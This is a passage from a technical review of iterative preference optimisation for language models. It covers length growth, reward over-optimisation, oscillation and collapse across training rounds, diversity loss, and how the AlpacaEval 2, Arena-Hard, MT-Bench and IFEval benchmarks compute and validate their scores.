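| IPO | 17.11 | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 |
| SPPO | 17.11 | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 |

SPPO ends 6.2 points ahead of DPO. But IPO also does without the Bradley-Terry model and ends below DPO, so dropping the assumption can't be enough by itself. The DPO baseline also seems weak. Snorkel AI's model, which had the same starting point and labeller, reached 26.4% with three rounds of DPO. Later work by He and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of Wu and colleagues, reported about 30% for three rounds of iterative DPO, also starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Their settings may have differed in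 other ways, but their DPO result is further above the table's DPO result than SPPO's is. The baseline's accuracy on GSM8K also fell from 41.9% to 32.3%, while SPPO's rose slightly to 42.7%.

The labels contained little information about cyclic preferences. PairRM can represent them, but Wu and colleagues formed each pair from the responses with the highest and lowest average scores. The regression also gives each response a single number, its average win rate. When Wu and colleagues estimated this number from only the winner and loser instead of all five responses, the final score barely changed, from 28.5% to 28.3%. Practical DNO uses numerical scores, which cannot form cycles.

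Theory also suggests that the methods should behave alike at this scale. Within a round, each one ranks responses by a single quantity. With independent pairs from the current policy, DPO's ranking matches the ranking by win rate, as the equation for IPO showed. The methods can respond to preference cycles only because the opponent changes between rounds, which also happens in iterative DPO. Three rounds on different prompts give that change little time to have an effect. SPPO's advantage more plausibly comes from its separate targets for winners and losers, or from better-chosen settings.

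AlpacaEval 2 is also poorly suited to detecting the theoretical benefit of a Nash policy, which is protection against the worst-case opponent. It measures the win rate against one fixed opponent, which is the kind of objective IPO optimises. A Nash policy may win less often against any particular baseline in exchange for that protection. Testing for the benefit would require a labeller whose preferences contain known cycles, equally careful tuning of every loss, and a search for the policy that beats each trained model most often.

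## What goes wrong over repeated rounds

Small errors caused by flaws in the labels or the loss can grow over repeated rounds, because the policy that has learned a flaw also generates the next round's responses. An offline run doesn't have this feedback, since its set of responses is fixed. Some of these errors don't show in the training loss or the labeller's scores.

### Longer and longer answers

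Suppose a policy's responses average 400 tokens, with a standard deviation of 100. Their quality doesn't depend on their length, but the labeller's score rises by 0.1 for every 100 extra tokens. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labeller then prefers a response that is 100 tokens longer than an equally good rival 52.5% of the time, a bias few people would notice. At β = 0.1, however, the optimal policy multiplies a response's odds by $e$ for every 100 extra tokens. If lengths are normally distributed, this raises the average to 500 tokens.

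With a fixed reference policy, the average response length stays at 500 tokens in later rounds. If each round's policy becomes the next reference, the average reaches 600 after two rounds and 700 after three. If the spread of lengths also grows, staying at a quarter of the average, the average reaches about 925 tokens after three rounds. Length can grow faster still in a real loop, because a fixed reward model ranks the longer of two equally good responses first every time, and DPO uses only the ranking.

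In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral-based model for three rounds, updating the reference model each time. From the second round on, the labels came from Starling-RM-34B, the reward model that the Meta-Rewarding team suspected of favouring long responses. The mean response length grew from 1,376 to about 5,600 characters, and responses contained meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning. Responses also more than doubled in length in the self-rewarding experiment described earlier.

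Their remedy, iLR-DPO, adds the difference in length to the DPO margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LR-DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big] + \alpha\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the log ratio to the previous round's policy, $|y|$ is the length in tokens, and α was 0.02 from the second round on. If the winner is 50 tokens longer than the loser, the extra term adds 1 to the margin and lowers the pair's initial weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.27; if it is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. At the optimum, the policy's implicit reward is the labeller's reward minus 0.02 per token. Unlike the penalty that Dong and colleagues subtracted from the score, this term never changes which response wins.

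| | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Raw win rate | Mean length (characters) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7 | 12.4 | 1,376 | 13.0 |
| One round of DPO | 29.6 | 30.4 | about 2,060 | 22.1 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | 45.5 | 57.6 | about 5,600 | 18.1 |
| Three rounds, iLR-DPO | 50.5 | 50.3 | 2,045 | 20.7 |

In 2024 the model's final score made it the first open model to match the benchmark's baseline, a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The Arena-Hard result doesn't support the phrase "GPT-4 level" in the paper's subtitle. Three rounds with the penalty scored slightly lower on Arena-Hard than a single round of ordinary DPO. A per-token penalty also applies equally to padding and useful detail.

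Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, attribute longer answers to the loss as well as the labeller. They trained Mistral-7B for one round on pairs labelled by PairRM. The trained policy's answers averaged 2,198 characters when the pairs contained its own responses, compared with 1,623 when they were public pairs of other models' responses. The average similarity between winning and losing responses was 0.86 in the policy's own pairs and 0.64 in the public ones. Shen and colleagues suspect that the reward model struggles to rank such similar responses and that DPO still forces the policy to separate them.

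Their loss takes into account whether the reference policy agrees with the label. Let $s_{\text{ref}} = \log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big)$, which is positive if the reference policy already favours the winner. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AIPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)-\alpha\, s_{\text{ref}}\big]\Big)\Big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}\Big].$$

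The last term is the likelihood term that Pang and colleagues used for reasoning. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a pair with $s_{\text{ref}} = 20$ starts with a weight of 0.73 and one with $s_{\text{ref}} = -20$ starts with 0.27. Longer responses have lower probabilities, so the reference policy tends to give the winner the higher probability when the winner is shorter. The new loss therefore works partly as a length penalty, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, though the correlation between $s_{\text{ref}}$ and the difference in length is only −0.47.

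On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AIPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2%, against 38.8% for SPPO, with slightly shorter responses and about the same Arena-Hard score. On Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B it also did better than SPPO, but its responses were longer. The objective has a less visible cost. Without the likelihood term, its optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha}\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

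so each round sharpens the reference policy, whatever the labels are. This resembles self-rewarding, in which a policy becomes more confident in what it already writes.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Excessive length is one example of reward over-optimisation. A reward model might learn from responses of 200 to 600 tokens, among which the longer ones were better. It then gives a 2,000-token response a high score, although people would find it tedious. A policy that keeps raising its score will leave the range in which score and quality rise together, and quality can then fall while the score keeps rising.

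Labelling fresh samples with the same frozen reward model doesn't correct the errors in that model. Fresh labels correct the policy's implicit reward where it differs from the reward model. But where the reward model differs from people's preferences, a policy that follows it more closely will exploit its errors more fully. Correcting those errors takes new information about preferences.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much new labels in each round help. In each of four rounds, they used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of people to label pairs of new responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained a much smaller reward model on those labels, then used PPO to optimise a 410-million-parameter policy against it. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the policy's divergence from the SFT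 model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence if every round restarted from the SFT model.

The best version retrained the reward model on the labels from all rounds, so reward-model training takes longer each round. Using only the newest labels helped less. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every version. Starting each round from the latest policy was risky because such policies never recovered after over-optimising in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero. Dong and colleagues saw no harm from starting this way, but they used larger models and a much stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy.

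Retraining the reward model can also fail. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy's responses determine what the next reward model learns from, and that standard training ignores this influence. In their simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, the policy first approached the best action and then drifted away, even though every new label was correct. The drift was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true rewards.

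One remedy lowers the scores of responses that the reward model overrates, especially those whose scores are easy to change. Because the true reward is unknown, the practical version estimates the error from how the last retraining changed the reward model's predictions. If retraining lowered a response's score relative to that of the other response in the pair, the method assumes that the old score was too high and that some of the excess remains.

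In a test of this method, Llama-3.2-1B was fine-tuned on the best of eight responses, with a frozen language model supplying the preferences. Another model judged answers to 817 questions. With ties counted as half a win, the practical version beat standard training 52.5% of the time, and a version with access to the true preferences when choosing responses won 61.3% of the time. The smaller gain is barely distinguishable from chance, so a larger reward model may be a better use of resources.

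### When the winner becomes less probable

DPO can lower the winner's probability as long as the loser's falls further. This happens because the two responses share the model's weights. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of their log probabilities. A small DPO step moves the weights in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so the log probabilities change in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l \quad\text{(winner)}, \qquad g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2 \quad\text{(loser)}.$$

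Suppose the winner's and loser's gradients have lengths 1 and 1.5, and the responses are similar enough that $g_w\cdot g_l = 1.2$. The winner's log-probability then changes by −0.2 and the loser's by −1.05. The margin grows and the loss falls, although both responses have become less likely. The effect can reinforce itself, because improbable tokens generally have larger gradients, so making the loser less likely makes $g_l$ longer.

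The likelihood term adds a gradient term along $g_w$ alone. It greatly improved Pang and colleagues' results on GSM8K. Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from it in online and semi-online DPO on maths, which they explain by saying that the winners' log probabilities hardly fell in their runs. They refreshed the responses at least every 100 updates, whereas Pang and colleagues trained for a whole round on fixed pairs. The likelihood term therefore seems most useful when the policy trains for a long time on the same responses and the winners' probabilities fall noticeably.

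A fall in the winners' likelihood isn't always harmful. With Shen and colleagues' loss, scores improved despite the fall, although adding the likelihood term improved them further at a given response length. If the winner is a typical response from the policy itself, some of the lost probability may go to better responses. Because the likelihood term divides by length, it also raises the probability of each token more strongly in a short winner than in a long one, and Lanchantin and colleagues saw signs that it favours short responses.

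### How sampling changes the ranking

Even perfect labels don't guarantee a stable loop. Chen, He and colleagues (*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, 2026) analyse IPO with unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution over a finite set of responses. IPO multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{p/\beta}$ and rescales, where $p$ is the response's win rate against the distribution $\mu$ that supplies the pairs. Changing only which responses appear in the pairs can therefore change the policy.

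Suppose A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is the only response that beats both others. But if the pairs contain all three equally often, A's win rate is 53% and B's is 63%, because B beats C so much more often than A does. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the solution produces B 2.7 times as often as A. A comes first only if C makes up less than a ninth of the samples. A loop that samples from its own policy would eventually put A first, since C loses to both others and disappears from the samples.

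Chen and colleagues prove that IPO keeps responses in the right order under any sampling distribution if preferences meet the strong form of transitivity, as Bradley-Terry preferences do. Without strong transitivity, no single sampling distribution works for all preferences. For any given preferences, some distribution leads IPO to rank first a response that beats all others, but finding that distribution requires knowing the preferences.

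Sampling also affects how far apart the policy's probabilities for two responses move. Suppose two good responses have Bradley-Terry scores of 1 and 0, and many bad ones have a score of −5. Against the bad responses, both good ones win more than 99% of the time, so IPO at β = 0.1 changes the odds of generating one good response rather than the other by only 4%. Against either good response, their win rates differ by 23 percentage points, and IPO changes those odds by a factor of 10. Each round therefore separates the good responses more sharply as the policy stops generating bad ones.

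### Oscillation, collapse and convergence

To study many rounds, Chen and colleagues let both the reference and the samples depend on the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{\rho}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\rho}\,\exp\big(P(y\succ\mu_t)/\beta\big), \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0.$$

The reference model stays fixed when ρ = 0 and is fully refreshed when ρ = 1. A fraction λ of the samples are on-policy, and the rest come from a fixed source $\pi_0$.

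Consider a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, and let the original reference and the fixed source be uniform. Writing each response a third of the time is a resting point, but the loop moves away from it and keeps oscillating if

$$\rho^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

This holds at every β when the reference is fully refreshed and there is any on-policy sampling. It holds for β below about 0.115 when the reference is fixed, the samples are fully on-policy and the preferences follow the 70% cycle from earlier sections. The table shows results, in percentages, from a simulation of that fixed-reference loop, starting from a policy that favours A.

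| Round | A, β = 0.05 | B, β = 0.05 | C, β = 0.05 | A, β = 0.2 | B, β = 0.2 | C, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 3.3 | 80.5 | 31.6 | 21.2 | 47.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 88.3 | 11.4 | 25.3 | 38.3 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 0.1 | 33.8 | 37.1 | 29.1 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 96.0 | 36.0 | 31.8 | 32.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 97.1 | 2.8 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 34.8 |
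| 6 | 97.4 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 33.7 |

At β = 0.2, the policy settles within six rounds at a probability of about one third for each of the three responses. At β = 0.05, it jumps to whichever response beats the one it currently makes most likely, and the swings grow. The policy from round 3 beats the one from round 2 in 64% of comparisons, so an evaluation against the previous round would show progress even though the policy is cycling through the same responses.

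The loop converges to a single policy from any starting point, whatever the preferences, if

$$\rho + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\|P-\tfrac12\big\| < 1,$$

where the norm measures how far the table of preference probabilities is from all coin flips. For the 70% cycle it is 0.35, so a fixed reference and fully on-policy samples guarantee convergence for β above about 0.17. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

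Collapse is the corresponding danger when preferences have a clear order. If they are strongly transitive with no two responses equivalent, and the reference is fully refreshed, the policy ends up writing only the best response. With partial refreshing, setting $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$ in the update gives

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\frac{P(y\succ\mu)}{\beta(1-\rho)}\Big).$$

Partial refreshing thus has the same resting points as a fixed reference with a smaller β. At ρ = 0.95, a nominal β of 0.2 acts like 0.01. In this formula, the original reference keeps its full weight, and the policy concentrates because the other factor becomes so large. Chen and colleagues argue instead that a more diverse reference cannot prevent concentration because its influence fades over the rounds.

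They also ran the update for 3,000 rounds on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people scored on several qualities. Oscillation and concentration both increased with ρ and with λ/β. These were calculations on sets of four responses, not training runs, and the 118 cyclic sets arose from scoring different pairs on different qualities. A reward model's labels contain no cycles, so oscillation is mainly a concern when people or comparison models do the labelling. Collapse can happen without cycles, and the paper also finds both behaviours in DPO.

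The remedies are a larger β, a more stable reference model and some samples from outside the policy. All of them limit learning to some extent, and outside samples also reduce the benefit of using fresh responses.

### Fixed or refreshed reference

Experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues seem to contradict the advice to keep the reference fixed. In online DPO on maths problems, training was more likely to break down when the reference was never refreshed, especially at higher training speeds. Responses became extremely short and the reward on held-out problems fell. Early in training, the model's shorter solutions were more often correct, so the pairs favoured short responses, and in the failing runs the model took this preference to an extreme. When the team refreshed the reference along with the generator, response length rose gradually.

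Their chat runs used a fixed reference and did not collapse in this way. Responses tended to grow because the reward model gave longer ones higher scores, so the team chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted score. The maths runs used β = 0.1 and the chat runs β = 0.01, which may explain part of the difference. With a fixed reference, a pair's weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference on each response, summed over hundreds of tokens. If the winner's log ratio is 50 below the loser's, the weight is 0.99 at β = 0.1 but 0.62 at β = 0.01. A few pairs can therefore dominate an update at the larger β. If the reference is refreshed at every update, every pair has a weight of 0.5.

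The theory and the experiments also concern different kinds of stability. Chen and colleagues assume that every round reaches its exact optimum and study where the sequence ends up. The maths runs took small, noisy steps and failed before reaching an endpoint. Refreshing the reference may be reasonable for a limited run with checkable answers, where concentrating on correct solutions does little harm to accuracy. With a learned reward model, a fixed reference limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors.

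Refreshing did not preserve variety. In the maths runs, the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across possible tokens, fell sharply with semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO. Offline DPO showed no such fall, but entropy was measured on responses from the starting model, so the measurement could have missed a fall. Entropy fell less in chat training. Adding a term to the loss that rewards higher entropy did not reliably keep entropy stable.

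DPO runs also often diverged suddenly. Raising epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser, made this less common. Adam divides the average gradient by a measure of its recent size plus epsilon. If epsilon is tiny, the step stays about the same size even when the gradient has almost vanished, so noise moves the weights as much as a real signal. For a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$, an epsilon of $10^{-8}$ leaves the step at 99% of full size, while $10^{-4}$, the value in the maths runs, cuts it to 1%. The larger epsilon slows learning, but a higher learning rate or looser gradient clipping can offset this.

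### Lost diversity and lost abilities

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked output diversity across the training stages of 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

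| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | – | 93 |

DPO removed much more diversity from the Instruct version than from the Think version, probably because the Think version had little left after SFT. The variety of words often stayed the same or increased, so counting distinct phrases would have missed the loss. Some of the loss was desirable, since wrong answers add diversity. Among correct answers alone, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a set of coding problems.

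The training data can affect diversity as much as the loss does. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. Semantic diversity was 0.46 after SFT and 0.24 after DPO. When SFT used news articles instead, diversity was 0.30 both before and after DPO. Larger models may lose more diversity. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories than their base models, and the variety generally shrank with model size. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they should match, so a reduction isn't always a fault.

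All these measurements compare models before and after single training stages. Evidence on diversity over repeated DPO rounds is scarcer, and the closest is the falling entropy in the maths runs. Losing diversity would matter more in a loop, because the next round needs responses that differ in quality. If the samples are nearly identical, the best and worst are hard to tell apart and the preference labels become mostly noise. Broader SFT data seems to help. In Olmo 3, the Instruct version's SFT stage started from the Think version's SFT model and recovered a median of 40% of the diversity lost in the Think version's SFT, probably because the Instruct data came from more sources.

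A model can get worse at other tasks while its scores from the labeller improve. Between the first and second rounds of iLR-DPO, the reward model's average score for the policy's responses rose from −5.28 to −4.31, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.7% to 66.4%. It was 65.8% after the third round, compared with 72.0% for the starting model. Training on chat alone also lowered maths accuracy in Lanchantin and colleagues' runs, but training on batches that mixed chat with maths problems raised it above the starting model's. Stopping earlier is another option, since DICE lost most of its gain in the third round.

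## How the instruction-following benchmarks produce a score

Most of the results so far come from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and many papers also report MT-Bench. In all three, the model under test answers a fixed set of prompts, and another language model, the judge, assesses the answers. The benchmarks differ in what the judge compares each answer with and in how its verdicts are converted into a score.

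### AlpacaEval 2

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, chosen to resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford University. The first version compared responses with those of OpenAI's Davinci-003. AlpacaEval 2 uses the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge.

For each prompt, the judge reads the model's response and the baseline's in random order and returns the probability that it prefers the model's. A probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a win. The raw win rate is the average over all 805 prompts, so that response adds about 0.09 percentage points to the score. The baseline would score 50% against itself.

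At first AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length, because people in their data also tended to prefer longer responses. Once the leaderboard became popular, models began to gain from length in ways that would probably not have worked on people. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the raw score depended on length. GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary responses when the prompt asked for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when it asked for concise answers.

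### Length control as a regression

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's responses were as long as the baseline's. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and prompt $x$, the predicted chance of a win is

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\phi_m\tanh\big(\Delta_x/s\big)}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big).$$

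Here $\Delta_x$ is the length of the model's response minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so extra length has less and less effect. The last term accounts for differences in difficulty between prompts. A joint fit across all models on the leaderboard gives the difficulties $\gamma_x$, and a separate fit for each model gives the other coefficients, so adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores.

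To get the length-controlled win rate, the procedure sets the length term to zero, keeps the other two terms and averages the predictions over the prompts.

Suppose a prompt has average difficulty ($\gamma_x = 0$) and a baseline response of 2,000 characters, with $\theta_m-\theta_b = -0.5$, $\phi_m = 1$ and $s = 2{,}000$. The table shows the predictions for responses of different lengths.

| Length (characters) | Length term | Predicted win rate | With the length term at zero |
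|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.46 | 27.6% | 37.8% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | +0.76 | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| 8,000 | +1.00 | 62.1% | 37.8% |

A model that would otherwise lose to the baseline wins on the raw score if it writes twice as much as the baseline, but controlling for length removes the whole gain.

In practice the correction is less complete, because the regression has to estimate $\phi_m$ from how a model's win rate varies with length across prompts. If a model writes far more than the baseline on nearly every prompt, the tanh is close to 1 throughout, and the regression can't distinguish the effect of length from the model's general quality. The correction can also remove real differences in quality. If a model's answers to some prompts are longer because they contain more useful content, it will win more often on those prompts, and the regression will attribute some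 of that to length.

Length control brought GPT-4 Turbo's scores for the concise and detailed prompts much closer together, at 41.9% and 51.6%, but did not eliminate the gap. The correction also changes how preference-trained models compare with others. A version of Snorkel AI's iterative DPO model that picked the best of 16 responses averaged 2,616 characters, and its score fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters, and its score rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, almost eliminating the 19-point gap between the two models. The correction barely changes the score of a model that already writes about as much as the baseline, such as the one trained with iLR-DPO.

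Length control also creates an incentive to cut every poor response to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to brevity. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's responses, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a mild penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, which reduced that rate to 12.2%.

### Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard uses more difficult prompts, taken from real conversations on Chatbot Arena. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, began with 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, conversations with more than one turn and text in languages other than English. Software then grouped the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities:

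- specificity
- domain knowledge
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- real-world application

The team dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five. They then drew two prompts from each of 250 randomly chosen topics. They acknowledge that the resulting 500 prompts lean towards programming, mathematics and other technical work.

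The selection of prompts makes a large difference. The same procedure, applied to WildChat, chose 250 prompts that produced a ranking of models close to that of human voters, with a rank correlation of 0.92. For 250 random WildChat prompts, the correlation was only 0.46.

The baseline in the original version is GPT-4 from March 2023, and the usual judge is the same GPT-4 Turbo as in AlpacaEval 2. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the two responses and gives one of five verdicts: the first is much better than the second, slightly better, tied, slightly worse or much worse. It then repeats the comparison with the responses in the opposite order, because judges tend to favour a particular position. The 500 prompts therefore yield 1,000 verdicts.

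A "much better" verdict counts as three wins, a "slightly better" verdict as one, and a tie as half a win for each side. If the judge strongly prefers a response in the first order and slightly prefers the baseline's in the second, the response has three wins and one loss, or 75%.

These weights can change which model comes out ahead. Suppose a model's 1,000 verdicts consist of 200 strong wins, 200 slight wins, 100 ties, 450 slight losses and 50 strong losses. Its ordinary win rate is 45%, counting each tie as half a win. The weighted count is 850 wins to 650 losses, so its Arena-Hard score is 56.7%.

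To calculate the confidence interval, the software draws a new set of verdicts at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. Li and colleagues did this 100 times and used the range of the middle 95% of the results. The interval accounts for chance variation in which prompts and verdicts the benchmark contains, but not for other sources of variation, such as the random seed of a training run.

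### Style control and version 2.0

Arena-Hard's style control extends the idea behind length control to formatting. It adds four features to the scoring model: the differences in length and in the density of headers, bold text and lists. When Li and colleagues instructed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to give more detail, its score without style control rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7.

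They conclude that nobody can game the controlled score through length or formatting. The results support this for attempts to raise the score, but in one case the correction seems to have gone too far. Asking a model for more formatting barely changed its uncontrolled score but lowered its controlled score by almost seven points, to 34.9.

Version 2.0 replaced the prompts, the baseline and the judge. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the project's code, this version has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, counts 253 coding and 247 mathematics prompts in the hard set, where the baseline is o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The official judge is Google's Gemini 2.5 with style control, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is the alternative.

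Scores from version 2.0 are not comparable with scores from the original. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, has a published score of 48.6% on version 2.0. Yorke reproduced this closely, getting 48.0% (90% interval 46.3% to 50.3%) by fitting the style effects jointly with the published judgements of 27 other models. With a joint fit, the choice of other models can affect a style-controlled score. AlpacaEval avoids this by using separate fits.

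### Bradley-Terry scores for whole models

Arena-Hard converts its weighted wins to a score with the Bradley-Terry model. Each language model $m$ has a single score $\theta_m$, and the chance that its response beats the baseline's is $\sigma(\theta_m-\theta_b)$, where $\theta_b$ is the baseline's score. AlpacaEval's regression uses the same formula with added terms for length and prompt. The DPO loss is also based on the Bradley-Terry assumption, but applies it to individual responses rather than whole language models.

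With a fixed baseline, the Bradley-Terry assumption has little effect on the scores. Every model is compared with only one opponent, so the fit can set each model's score independently and reproduce its weighted win rate exactly. Without style control, the Bradley-Terry step only converts that win rate to a different scale.

The assumption matters when people use the scores to rank two models that were not compared directly. Suppose model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If B is the baseline, A scores 70% and C scores 30%, although C would win 70% of comparisons with A. If A is the baseline, C comes first and B last. Dubois and colleagues rely on the assumption when they use their regression to predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard.

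Chatbot Arena, which these benchmarks try to approximate, depends more heavily on the Bradley-Terry model. Each vote compares only two models, whose names are hidden until the vote is cast, and each model is compared with many others, so the site has to combine the results into a ranking. *Arena-Rank*, the ranking software released by the site's operator, LMArena, implements this model. If voters preferred model A to B, B to C and C to A, the ranking would average out the cycle, as a reward model does with cycles between responses.

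### MT-Bench

MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn conversations, each with a request and a follow-up. GPT-4 scores each response from 1 to 10 without comparing it to a baseline, and the final score is the average over all 160 responses. If a model's answer to a request for a travel article earns a 9 and its rewrite in the second turn earns a 7, the conversation averages 8.

Strong models bunch near the top because the scale ends at 10. Suppose a model gets a 10 on 60% of its responses and a 9 on the rest, for an average of 9.6. A second model that is better on every prompt could win every direct comparison, but its average can be at most 0.4 points higher, because a response that is better than a 10 also gets a 10.

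The small number of responses adds to the problem. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% interval around the average extends about 0.23 points in each direction, which can include the scores of several strong models. Li and colleagues compared 20 models and counted the pairs whose 95% intervals did not overlap. Of the 190 pairs, there were 43 such pairs on MT-Bench, 158 on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 166 on Arena-Hard.

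### IFEval

IFEval needs no judge because its 541 prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or a ban on commas. A response to "Describe Kyoto in at least 300 words without using commas" passes if the program counts at least 300 words and finds no commas. The strict version checks the response as written, while the loose version also accepts a response that passes once formatting marks or an introductory or closing line are removed.

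The program always returns the same result for the same response, and running it incurs no fees. But it does not check whether the description of Kyoto is accurate, or even about Kyoto.

### Agreement with human votes

The usual argument for trusting a benchmark is that it ranks models in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena. Spearman's correlation measures this agreement, and is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) repeated the test with newer models, and the table compares its results with the earlier ones.

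| | Dubois and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the human ranking | Early 2024 | 13 April 2024 | 18 April 2025 |
| Models compared | 38 | 20 | 23 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.94 | – | 0.76 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Arena-Hard | – | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| MT-Bench | – | 0.90 | – |
| IFEval, loose | – | – | 0.92 |

Li and colleagues give a figure of 98.6% for Arena-Hard in their summary, but it comes from a more favourable comparison. That comparison applies style control to both rankings and counts human votes only on hard English prompts, the kind that Arena-Hard contains. This is reasonable for a benchmark of hard prompts, but it makes the figure less informative about ordinary requests.

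AlpacaEval's fall is the most striking change. In April 2025, its length-controlled win rate matched the human ranking no better than its raw win rate did, although the human ranking was itself controlled for style. AlpacaEval gave Google's Gemma-2-9B a length-controlled win rate of 44.9% and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B 39.2%, while human voters ranked them 74th and 22nd. Arena-Hard put the two in the same order as the voters, scoring them 40.5 and 65.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that the stronger models in their set are harder to rank. Developers may also have tuned their models to AlpacaEval, which had been public for about two years.

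IFEval, which uses a program to check word counts and keywords, predicted the human ranking about as well as Arena-Hard did and much better than AlpacaEval. This is a reason for caution about judging benchmarks by their correlation with human rankings. When the models range from 2 billion parameters to the best commercial systems of the time, almost any sign of general ability will produce a high correlation.

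### Why this says little about close variants

Papers on iterative DPO usually compare two versions of one model that differ only in their training. A high correlation across many models is weak evidence that a benchmark can rank such a pair correctly, because the correlation mostly reflects large differences between models. Suppose a benchmark ranked 38 models but swapped first with second, third with fourth, and so on. All 19 of those close comparisons would be wrong, yet the correlation would be 0.996, higher than the 0.98 for length-controlled AlpacaEval.

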